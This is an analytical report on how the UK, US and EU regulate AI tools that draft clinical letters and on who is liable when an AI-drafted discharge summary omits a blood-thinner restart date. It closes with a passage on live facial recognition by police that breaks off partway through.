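Ambient voice technology listens to a consultation and drafts notes or a letter from it. In 2026 the MHRA clarified that these products are not medical devices if they are intended "solely" for transcription, summarising clinical conversations, drafting letters or suggesting clinical codes for a clinician to review. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the agency advised users of such products to consider carefully what information and practices they need for safe deployment.

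The Royal College of Physicians objected. Earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to have Class I registration to join the NHS's registry of voice tools. The College calls the tools "inference machines" because they determine which parts of a conversation are important enough to include. If an omission from a summary harms a patient, the College expects more of the responsibility to fall on individual clinicians and trusts. It also objects to the weight the MHRA gives to stated purpose, since similar products could face different rules because of their marketing.

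The two kinds of tool are similar. NHS England's discharge tool, which drafts a letter for a clinician to review, is a medical device, while a program that drafts a clinic letter from a conversation need not be one. A reasonable defence of this distinction is that a doctor who has just spoken to a patient can check the draft against her memory, whereas a doctor signing a discharge summary may never have read the specialist's note. The defence is weaker if the clinic doctor reads all her letters at the end of the day, after seeing twenty patients.

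Restoring Class I registration would help less than the College's objection suggests, because manufacturers would still assess their own products. But the MHRA would know which tools are in use, and manufacturers would have to report serious incidents. If five hospitals each see one missing restart date, each may treat it as a doctor's mistake, but a regulator that receives all five reports can see that the same software drafted every letter.

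Anne Kinderlerer, the College's digital health lead, warned that weak regulation now could lead to a loss of confidence after a serious failure, and then to unnecessarily strict rules. If she is right, developers have their own reason to want some oversight.

### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

In September 2025, the MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by a hospital doctor and a GP, to advise on a new framework. The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the existing rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a statement by the technology trade association techUK, reports that two thirds of industry respondents said the rules restricted innovation.

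The Commission found that many developers declare their own AI products to be Class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. It concluded that some of these products may need more than self-registration before hospitals use them. ABHI, a trade association for medical device companies, had told the MHRA that enforcement was especially hard to see for self-declared products. It said that regulators traditionally look for tangible failures, such as a broken part, while software harms people indirectly through misleading outputs and too much trust. The apixaban letter is an example, because nothing broke and the harm came a month later.

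The Commission recommends staged authorisation for new AI models. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. The official press release, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Under this scheme, Chelsea and Westminster might have had to measure how often drafts omitted medicines instructions before a second trust could start. The scheme's value will depend on how demanding the safety test is, and a count of how often doctors accepted the drafts would reveal little about whether the drafts were safe.

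The Commission also wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to share responsibility, each with distinct duties. In techUK's summary, nobody should be responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. This principle is close to the argument that responsibility should follow control, and it would protect a doctor who could not have known which notes the model received.

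Contracts are the main way to put this into practice. Recommendation 28, described in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, would have contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers allocate responsibility for risk controls and regulatory compliance. HTN reports that the Commission does not want frontline staff to carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A useful contract for a drafting tool might require the developer to list the records the model receives and give notice before changing the model, and the hospital to check a sample of letters each month. Hospitals with little bargaining power may struggle to get such terms unless the NHS writes a standard contract. Patients are not parties to the contract, so it cannot by itself settle whom they may sue.

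In a summary of the call for evidence, the National Commission's chairs wrote that governance, oversight or training might deal with some problems better than national rules. Governance might do so by, for example, giving doctors protected time for checking. The evidence for training is discouraging, because teaching people about automation bias has done little to reduce it.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Acceptance did not immediately change the law. According to *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the MHRA will consult by spring 2027 on which software counts as a device and how to classify it. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) adds that ministers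 would then change the definitions and classes through secondary legislation. The current rules will therefore cover the NHS tool for some time, perhaps while it spreads to many more hospitals.

Two of the planned reforms could have opposite effects on drafting tools. The MHRA intends to judge a product's purpose by its functions, design and context of use as well as the manufacturer's description, which would address the College's complaint about marketing. It is also considering exempting certain software and AI products. If the exemptions cover any tool whose text a clinician reviews, a developer could still avoid device rules for a tool that determines what a GP learns about a patient's medicines.

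The MHRA also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on plans that set limits in advance for changes to an AI device. Such a plan might let the developer of a discharge tool install a new language model without fresh approval if tests on 500 old cases showed no increase in omissions. Burges Salmon reports that the agency will also explore "master files" for general-purpose models. A company could file details of its model once, and developers who build on it could refer to that file. This would suit NHS England, which depends on models it did not make.

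### The American exemption for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some health software from the legal definition of a device, and so from the control of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that supports clinical decisions qualifies if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
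2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition matters most here. It depends on what the developer intends the professional to do, so a developer can meet it with clear explanations and links to sources even if busy doctors seldom open them. It also concerns the basis for recommendations that the software presents, so it offers some protection against wrong advice but very little against omissions. A doctor can review why a draft says "apixaban stopped", but if the draft omits the restart date, it gives her no basis for the omission to review.

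A plain discharge summary might not contain a recommendation. The Act separately exempts electronic patient record software that stores, transfers or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, but not software that interprets or analyses records for diagnosis or treatment. A model that selects the facts a GP will need for treatment arguably analyses the record, so a developer would be unwise to assume that the exemption applies. The FDA can also regulate an exempt function as a device if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

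The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. The 2022 version had excluded software from the exemption from device rules if it gave one specific treatment recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not plan to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. "Restart apixaban on 14 March" could qualify. The change makes sense when the only alternatives to list would be bad ones. However, the FDA reasoned in 2022 that people are more likely to accept a single answer without question, and that risk remains under the new policy.

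Most American medical AI gets no federal review and probably no state review either, according to Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). He considers the FDA's full process too slow and expensive for many products. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations that leave most of the work to individual hospitals. Cohen and his colleagues think this may be too much for small ones. A rural hospital that can't pay a team to test a drafting tool on its own records, as a large hospital can, may have to trust the supplier.

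### What Medicare requires of hospitals

To receive payment from Medicare, American hospitals must meet the federal conditions of participation, whether or not their software is a medical device. These conditions include 42 CFR 482.43, which requires a qualified person to develop each discharge plan or supervise its development. An AI agent could therefore draft a plan only under supervision. The rule does not specify how closely the qualified person must check a draft.

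Other parts of the same rule are more demanding. When a patient leaves, the hospital must send the practitioners responsible for follow-up all necessary medical information about the patient's illness and treatment. A letter without the restart date for a blood thinner would probably breach this duty, whether a doctor or a model wrote it. This makes the Medicare rule better suited to catching omissions than the FDA's exemption, because an inspector can check the letter against what the next clinician needed to know.

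The hospital must also regularly review a representative sample of discharge plans, including those of patients who returned within 30 days. Similar sampling makes sense for AI drafts, provided that staff also read the records behind the plans. The woman in the apixaban case had her stroke 34 days after the model drafted her summary, so the 30-day rule would not have required the hospital to include her plan.

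Medicare can end its agreement with a hospital that breaks the conditions, but losing that income could close the hospital. Medicare usually requires a plan of correction instead. The rule therefore works better for making a hospital improve its checks than for dealing with one bad letter.

### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union regulates medical software under its Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act adds duties for some of it. In *Snitem* (2017), decided under the earlier device directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a medical device without acting on the body. The software in that case used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses, and the Court distinguished it from software that only stores or transmits data. A language model that summarises a record does more than store it, but a developer could argue that rewriting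 a doctor's notes has no medical purpose of its own.

If the software is a device, Rule 11 sets its class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa. It moves to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product or its manufacturer's quality system. For most medical AI, whether this assessment is required also determines whether the product is high-risk under the AI Act.

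| Status of the software in the EU | Notified body involved | High-risk under the AI Act as a medical product |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | No | No |
| Class I device | Usually not | Usually not |
| Class IIa, IIb or III device | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act also lists high-risk uses separately, and these include emergency triage of patients but not the drafting of discharge letters.

Read literally, Rule 11 could put a discharge tool in a very high class, because a GP uses the letter to decide what to prescribe, and a wrong decision about apixaban can lead to a stroke. Yet if the developer persuades regulators that the tool only does paperwork, no device rules apply. Developers therefore have a strong reason to describe their tools as administrative and to avoid features that would make their medical role obvious. A function that flagged apixaban as missing from the discharge list would make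 letters safer, but it could also make the software a device. British device rules derive from older EU directives that lack Rule 11, which helps explain why a tool could be Class I in London but in a higher class in Paris.

For medical software, the main effect of the 2026 Omnibus was to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight under Article 14, until August 2028. Device law still applies in the meantime, but European hospitals must wait longer before they can insist on those specific oversight features under the AI Act. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed simpler device rules that would relax software classification and stop most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices, arguing that developers should not have to satisfy two overlapping systems. This change would remove the oversight duties unless legislators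 added equivalent ones to device law.

### Should human review mean lighter regulation?

Regulators have good reason to give some credit to human review. A wrong letter that a doctor can correct is less dangerous than a wrong dose that a pump delivers by itself. Full device approval can also delay useful software, and delay harms patients when existing letters are poor, as many were in Imperial's evaluation.

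But the protection depends on how many errors doctors catch, which varies by tool. Suppose a regulator compares two drafting tools (the numbers here are invented).

| For every 1,000 letters | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drafts with a serious omission | 100 | 40 |
| Share of these that doctors miss | 30% | 90% |
| Letters that reach the GP with the omission | 30 | 36 |

Tool B writes much better drafts than Tool A, but more bad letters reach GPs because the doctors using it have stopped checking them. A regulator who tested only the software would prefer Tool B, and one who assumed that doctors catch every error would see no difference between the tools. Only a test of doctors using each tool would show that Tool A is slightly safer.

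Current rules do not reliably produce evidence that human review works. A manufacturer can promise human review at almost no cost to itself because the hospital supplies the doctor's time. It can also advertise how much time its tool will save, even if doctors save that time by checking less. Regulators should therefore treat human review like any other safety feature and ask for proof that it works before relaxing other requirements.

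A developer could run the test by planting 30 omissions among 60 old cases and asking doctors to check the drafts at their usual speed. At ten minutes a draft, this would take only ten hours of doctors' time. If they found all 30, the true miss rate would probably be below 10% for omissions of that kind. If they missed half, the regulator could require the software to list every stopped medicine with a restart instruction, or refuse lighter treatment. Doctors tend to take more care in a test, so a bad result would be more informative than a good one.

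Cohen points out that medical AI can perform very differently from one hospital to another, which is a serious objection to relying on a single test. For example, a doctor who cares for ten patients may catch omissions that a colleague covering forty would miss. Staged authorisation addresses this objection because each new hospital could repeat a smaller version of the test before using the tool widely. Without outside money or staff, small hospitals would still face the burden that worries Cohen.

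Regulators should ask for the most proof when a discharge letter to a GP lists the blood thinners or insulin a patient should take, and for much less when it only confirms an appointment.

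## Liability when an AI-assisted discharge harms a patient

Regulators use device rules to prevent harm, but the rules don't compensate patients who are harmed. To get compensation for her stroke, the woman in the constructed discharge case would have to bring a legal claim. The possible defendants are the doctor who signed the summary, the hospital, the developer of the drafting tool, and the GP who never restarted her apixaban.

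Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that very few claims over harm from AI have reached the English courts. Lawyers therefore rely heavily on a Legal Statement published on 7 July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers unintended harm. It does not bind any court, and the taskforce warns that it "is not intended to be legal advice", but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

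### What the patient must prove in England

The patient's main claim would be in negligence. She would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and so caused reasonably foreseeable harm. Duty is easy to prove against a doctor or hospital. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes a statement that gives the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient the same duty with or without AI. The same must be true of a doctor who signs a discharge summary.

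Judges decide whether a doctor breached the duty of care by asking whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what she did. This is the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, judges can also reject a common practice that has no logical defence. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce keeps this approach for AI. A professional who does not understand the tool, or fails to oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* points out that courts also consider guidance from professional bodies. The GMC's position that doctors remain responsible for their decisions could therefore influence a judge.

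The doctor might argue in her defence that everyone on her ward signs AI drafts after a quick read. If experts agreed that this was normal, she might pass the *Bolam* test, but a judge could still find the practice illogical because stopping a blood thinner can lead to a stroke. The patient could argue that any careful doctor who read "apixaban stopped" would have asked when it should restart, without having to prove that a careful doctor would have found the specialist's note.

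Causation is harder to prove. The patient must show that proper care would probably (with a likelihood above 50%) have prevented the stroke. For that, the doctor would have had to add the date, the GP to act on it, and the drug to work. *Antithrombotic Therapy to Prevent Stroke in Patients Who Have Nonvalvular Atrial Fibrillation* (Hart, Pearce and Aguilar, 2007) pooled the relevant trials and found that warfarin, an older blood thinner, reduced strokes by 64%. Apixaban works at least as well. Treatment would therefore have prevented about 64 of every 100 such strokes in untreated patients, so hers was probably avoidable. She would then be compensated for the whole stroke, with no 36% deduction. If the drug prevented only 40% of strokes, she would get nothing for hers, because English courts do not compensate patients for losing a less-than-even chance of avoiding an injury.

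This all-or-nothing rule matters if the patient blames the hospital only for failing to introduce a checklist. In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, a checklist halved the omissions that doctors missed, so it would have had an even chance of catching the one that harmed her. She would narrowly lose that argument because the chance must be better than even.

The patient might do better with evidence from the software itself. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. For example, an expert could run the same notes through the same model 100 times, with an added rule that every stopped medicine must have a restart instruction. If 85 drafts included the instruction, the patient would have good evidence that the rule would have prevented the error. This experiment is possible only if the hospital kept the notes and the developer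 kept that version of the model.

If those records are missing because the defendant breached its duty to keep them, the court can judge the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere traces this approach to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). A hospital that deletes its drafts to avoid embarrassment could therefore weaken its defence.

The taskforce also discusses two looser tests of causation. One applies when several wrongdoers together cause a harm that none of them would have caused alone. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the statement's example of two waste plants that together push a river over a pollution threshold. The patient probably doesn't need this test, because proper care by either the hospital doctor or the GP would have got the drug restarted. The other test, from *Fairchild* (2002), accepts a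 material increase in risk when science cannot establish the cause. The taskforce thinks courts might consider something similar for AI because it is opaque. That would considerably extend a rule that courts developed for workers exposed to asbestos.

### The signing doctor and her hospital

In the National Health Service, the patient would normally sue the hospital trust, not the doctor personally, because an employer is liable for negligence that its staff commit in the course of their work. The taskforce confirms that this rule, called vicarious liability, covers an employee who uses AI carelessly. It does not make the trust liable for the AI's own errors, because an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be negligent.

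The trust can also be negligent in its own right. Even if the doctor was not careless, the patient could base a claim on failures by the trust's managers, such as buying the tool without testing it or ignoring poor audit results.

A hospital also owes patients a non-delegable duty. It can pay someone else to provide part of their care, but it is still liable if that party is careless. In the taskforce's example, a trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool cannot escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. A&O Shearman reads this to mean that the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. The same duty probably covers discharge summaries, because telling a GP which medicines to continue is part of treating a patient.

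A non-delegable duty would help the patient most if the hospital had tested the tool properly and the developer had been careless. It may not help if nobody was careless, because the test from *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise it, requires the outside party to have been negligent in doing the work. A hospital could therefore argue that it is not liable for an error that a careful developer could not have foreseen. No English court appears to have decided whether that argument works for AI.

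NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that the state schemes for clinical negligence claims cover care involving AI. They still apply when staff use AI without approval, provided the staff are caring for NHS patients as part of their job. If a doctor pasted her notes into an unapproved chatbot and the patient was harmed, the patient would therefore still have a source of compensation. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

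### The GP

The hospital would probably argue that the GP should have noticed the problem. He knew that his patient had an irregular heartbeat and had taken apixaban to prevent a stroke. He could reply that a specialist team had stopped the drug after a dangerous bleed and that he had no reason to reverse its decision. Some responsible GPs might accept this for the first few days, but fewer would defend a GP who received the letter in early March and had still not asked about the drug by 9 April.

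The GP's mistake would not necessarily protect the hospital. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), a GP delayed sending a child to hospital, where staff then treated her negligently, and the Court of Appeal still held the GP practice liable. Here the hospital erred first, but the same reasoning applies. A second clinician's ordinary carelessness does not usually excuse the first, particularly when the first clinician's letter helped to cause it.

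If both are liable, the patient can recover all her compensation from either. The one who pays can then claim a share from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. This may matter less for NHS care in England, because NHS Resolution also runs the state scheme that covers GPs.

### The developer

The patient has no contract with the developer, so a negligence claim against the developer depends on whether it owed her a duty of care. In the taskforce's example, a company that makes a tool for reading scans may owe patients this duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm.

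Missing facts in discharge summaries fit this description well. The University of California researchers reported in 2025 that AI drafts contained about twice as many omissions as physicians' summaries, so a developer could hardly say in 2026 that it had never considered the problem. Still, it might have taken reasonable care by testing the model on thousands of old cases, telling the hospital which notes the model reads, and adding a rule for stopped medicines. If the date then disappeared in a way a competent programmer could not have predicted, the claim might fail.

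The company that made the underlying language model is a less likely defendant. The taskforce thinks such companies are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Summarising records is easy to foresee, but the company that adapted the model for hospitals had a better opportunity to test it on discharge letters.

According to A&O Shearman, a developer may be more likely to have accepted a duty if it has already issued updates to address risks. The firm thinks the risk of being sued for not fixing faults probably outweighs any incentive this creates to leave them alone, which seems right for a known fault that could cause a stroke.

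According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also says that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does by itself. An agent that wrote and sent discharge letters unaided would therefore expose its developer to more risk of liability than a tool whose letters a doctor must sign.

A patient could instead claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability. She would have to show that a defective product caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. The Act was written for physical goods, and the taskforce thinks it will generally cover AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggests that radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify, while a chatbot might not. A drafting tool that the hospital uses over the internet probably falls outside the Act.

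### Negligence by not using AI

A professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives three examples from the statement: a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is extremely effective at finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could check, and a solicitor who does not mention AI-assisted review to a client with a huge number of documents.

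The radiologist's case depends on the system being very effective and reasonably priced. Discharge drafting tools do not yet meet that standard, since the Dutch reviewers trusted doctors' summaries more often while Imperial's reviewers preferred the AI's. A doctor is therefore unlikely to be negligent for writing her own letters. If simple programs that compare medicines lists become cheap and common, a hospital may have more trouble defending its failure to buy one, whether or not the program uses AI.

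### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes claims against developers easier. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

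A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer that knows busy doctors skim cannot easily defend its tool as safe by pointing to instructions that a doctor must check every draft, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Even if the doctor also made a mistake, the developer would have to pay the patient in full and then try to recover a share from the hospital.

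To get evidence, the patient could ask a court to order disclosure once she had presented a plausible case. She might request the developer's tests for omissions and the prompts it used. The directive also lets courts presume some of what she has to prove:

| What the court presumes | When it can do so |
|---|---|
| A defect | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaches a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use |
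| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the draft contained the restart date and the doctor deleted it. A missing date is less obvious than a machine catching fire, so the patient would probably rely on the developer's failure to disclose or on technical complexity.

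The directive does not make doctors or hospitals strictly liable for the care they provide. However, a hospital that builds its own drafting tool may count as the tool's manufacturer. Hospitals that develop software to save money should take this into account.

Countries have put the directive into national law at different speeds. Germany published its Act on 27 October 2026. Its parliament added a power to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The court presumes a defect if the defendant disobeys a disclosure order, but not if a third party does. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Patients in countries that miss the deadline may be unable to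 rely on the directive directly against a private company.

The old rules will continue for products already on the market, so the two systems will overlap for about ten years. A patient harmed in 2027 could fall under the old rules if her hospital's tool dates from 2025. She would have a better argument for applying the new rules if the developer had since changed the tool substantially, perhaps by replacing the language model. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives two time limits for claims, three years from when the claimant knows of the harm and its cause, and normally ten years from when the product went on the market. The ten-year limit extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

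A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients who sue over someone's fault by letting national courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient suing a hospital over careless checking must therefore still rely on ordinary national rules, without the help the product directive gives her against the developer.

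### Malpractice and software claims in the United States

American patients mostly sue under state law. In a malpractice claim, the patient has to prove, usually with expert witnesses, that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and caused the injury. A hospital is liable for its employees, but many hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. In many states, the patient can also sue the hospital for its own failures, such as choosing unsafe equipment or supervising staff badly.

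Mello and Guha searched more than 800 American court cases about AI and ordinary software for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). Few of the cases involved AI, so Mello and Guha mostly drew lessons from older programs. They identified three common kinds of claim: that software for managing care was defective, that a doctor wrongly followed or rejected a program's advice, and that software inside a device malfunctioned. The apixaban case combines the first two, because the tool lost the date and the doctor accepted the result.

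Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge a tool's legal risk by how likely it is to make errors, how likely people are to catch them, how serious the harm would be, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A drafting tool that leaves out blood thinner instructions appears risky on the first three factors. The fourth depends on whether the patient can prove that the omission caused the injury, which is difficult.

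Product claims against software makers are harder. Some courts have held that software is not a product, because it isn't a physical object. Patients often have to show that a safer design was possible, which is difficult when nobody can explain why a model produced its output. This is easier for the woman with the ulcer. She can point to a form that no doctor can sign until every stopped medicine has a restart instruction, which is much simpler than redesigning a language model.

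*Lowe v. Cerner* shows that poor design can support a claim even when a clinician was using the software. A patient's family alleged that a confusing screen in a hospital's ordering program left the patient without the continuous oxygen monitoring the doctor wanted. A federal appeals court revived the claim in 2022. The program was ordinary software, whose design is easier to examine than a language model's.

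In *Raine v. OpenAI*, pending in California in 2026, Mr Raine's family claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. The outcome may affect when AI companies owe duties to the public, but it would be an imperfect guide to liability for discharge letters because no doctor reviewed the chatbot's responses before the user read them. The UnitedHealth case over nH Predict is also a poor guide, since it depends on an insurer's promise about who makes its decisions.

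The choice of defendant matters more in some American states than in England, because in those states each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. If a jury attributes 40% of the harm to the software developer and the patient cannot successfully sue the developer, she could lose 40% of her damages.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Juries decide many American malpractice trials, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for providing standard care and for following the AI. Doctors were therefore safer accepting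 advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not clearly protect them.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked about 1,300 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

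| What the participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the problem, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. The doctor in the apixaban case most resembles the radiologist in the second row, because she and the AI both left out the same fact. On this evidence, blaming the draft would not help her much.

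The result in the third row is a problem for hospitals that add automatic checks. If software had flagged apixaban and the doctor had dismissed the warning, jurors would probably have judged her more harshly. That is fair if the warnings are usually right, but less fair if she has to dismiss fifty false ones a day. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made some of them more sympathetic to the radiologist, particularly in the brain case. A hospital should therefore keep figures on false warnings as well as missed errors.

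These experiments measure first reactions to short written stories, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate before they decide. The studies were also about cancer treatment and scans, where people may expect more from AI than from a program that writes letters.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the hospital and the developer can determine who ultimately pays, whoever the patient sues. Midlands and Lancashire CSU, an NHS support unit, warns in *AI in UK Healthcare* that the risk falls on the healthcare provider when the contract doesn't deal clearly with liability. Kennedys' *The NHS healthtech and legal risk* explains that the provider may then have to prove that the supplier was negligent or broke the contract.

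Suppose, with invented figures, that a trust pays the woman £600,000 and a judge would hold the developer responsible for 40%. The trust could seek £240,000 from the developer. If their contract capped the developer's liability at £100,000, the trust would lose £140,000 of that and might spend much of the remaining £100,000 on lawyers. If the developer had instead agreed to cover all losses from omissions in its drafts, the trust could seek the full £600,000, though the developer might not be able to afford it.

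Mello and Guha warn American hospitals about contracts in which developers disclaim responsibility. They recommend that hospitals use competition between developers to negotiate for adequate insurance and for indemnities, which are promises to cover the hospital's losses. Even a good indemnity often has conditions, and a hospital might lose it by failing to provide the careful human review it promised in the contract.

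Insurance can leave another gap. Clyde & Co warns of policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions, a problem known as "silent AI". This concerns private clinics and developers more immediately than NHS trusts, because NHS Resolution has confirmed its cover. A private doctor should ask her insurer in writing whether it will pay if she signs a faulty AI draft. NHS Resolution advises trusts to require suppliers to carry suitable indemnity cover, since a bankrupt start-up is unlikely to be able to pay what it owes under an indemnity.

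### Does English law need to change?

The taskforce concludes that judges can adapt existing law to AI without a special liability regime. The Medical Protection Society, which defends and indemnifies doctors, agrees with the taskforce about whom patients are likely to sue but disputes that the result is fair. It argues that patients will sue the NHS or private clinicians even when the software is at fault, because product claims are hard for patients to bring. Taxpayers and doctors would then pay for mistakes that, in the society's view, developers were better placed to prevent. The society wants clear, shared liability, which it says would encourage developers to make safer products.

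The society has a financial interest in moving liability away from its members, but others share its concern. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith argue that courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects. NHS Resolution expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against developers. Neither has shown how often this happens. A trust can also seek a contribution from a developer even if the patient never sues the developer.

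A clinical negligence lawyer writing in JMW's *AI in the NHS* calls the society's fears misplaced because clinicians must use their own judgement to verify AI advice, and courts have adapted the standard of care to new techniques before. This is a good argument when a tool recommends the wrong treatment, but it is less convincing when a draft omits something, because verifying the draft does not reveal the omission.

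The taskforce is probably right that judges could decide the apixaban case under existing law. If the doctor, the hospital or the GP was careless, the 74-year-old woman, who has had a stroke, has a workable claim. But if everyone took reasonable care and the software still lost the date, she may get nothing. The taskforce acknowledges that without fault or a physical product, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

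The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, wants to close much of this gap. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose". The commission's *Product liability* page describes a consultation, open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, that proposes to treat software and AI systems as products. The final report should follow late in 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to change the law, so English patients may wait years. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains that Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU directive, but the rest of the United Kingdom does not.

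The commission proposes a compromise for claimants who have an arguable case but exceptional difficulty proving a defect. The developer could accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50% of the claimant's losses, or contest it and have to prove the product was not defective. If the woman's losses were £600,000, accepting the defect would normally cost the developer about £300,000. A developer with good test records might prefer to contest the claim, while one that never tested for omissions would have a strong reason to settle.

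This would help the patient prove that the tool was defective, but not that the defect caused her stroke. The commission does not propose a presumption of causation like the EU's, although it has asked for views on one, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026). She would still need evidence that her GP would have restarted the drug if the letter had included the date, and he might be reluctant to give it if she was also suing him.

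## Law and redress for AI monitoring in public places

The passer-by in the constructed station case could complain that the police had no right to scan his face, that the officers had too little evidence to search and hold him, and that nobody has compensated him. Different laws govern each complaint, so he could lose on one and win on another.

| Legal question | What decides it | In the station case |
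|---|---|---|
| May the police monitor this place at all? | Human rights and data protection law, and any specific law on the technology | Could they scan everyone at the station while looking for a man wanted for robbery? |
| What must officers establish before they use force or arrest someone? | The law on police powers | Did a match and a few seconds' comparison justify a search and 25 minutes' detention? |
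| Who compensates someone wrongly stopped? | Civil claims against the police or the supplier | Can the man recover anything, and from whom? |

Permission to run the cameras doesn't authorise officers to hold everyone the cameras flag. If officers stop the wrong person because of a reasonable mistake, they may owe that person no redress.

### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

On 23 February 2024, Metropolitan Police officers using live facial recognition near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson after the system matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. His brother was wanted by a court for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

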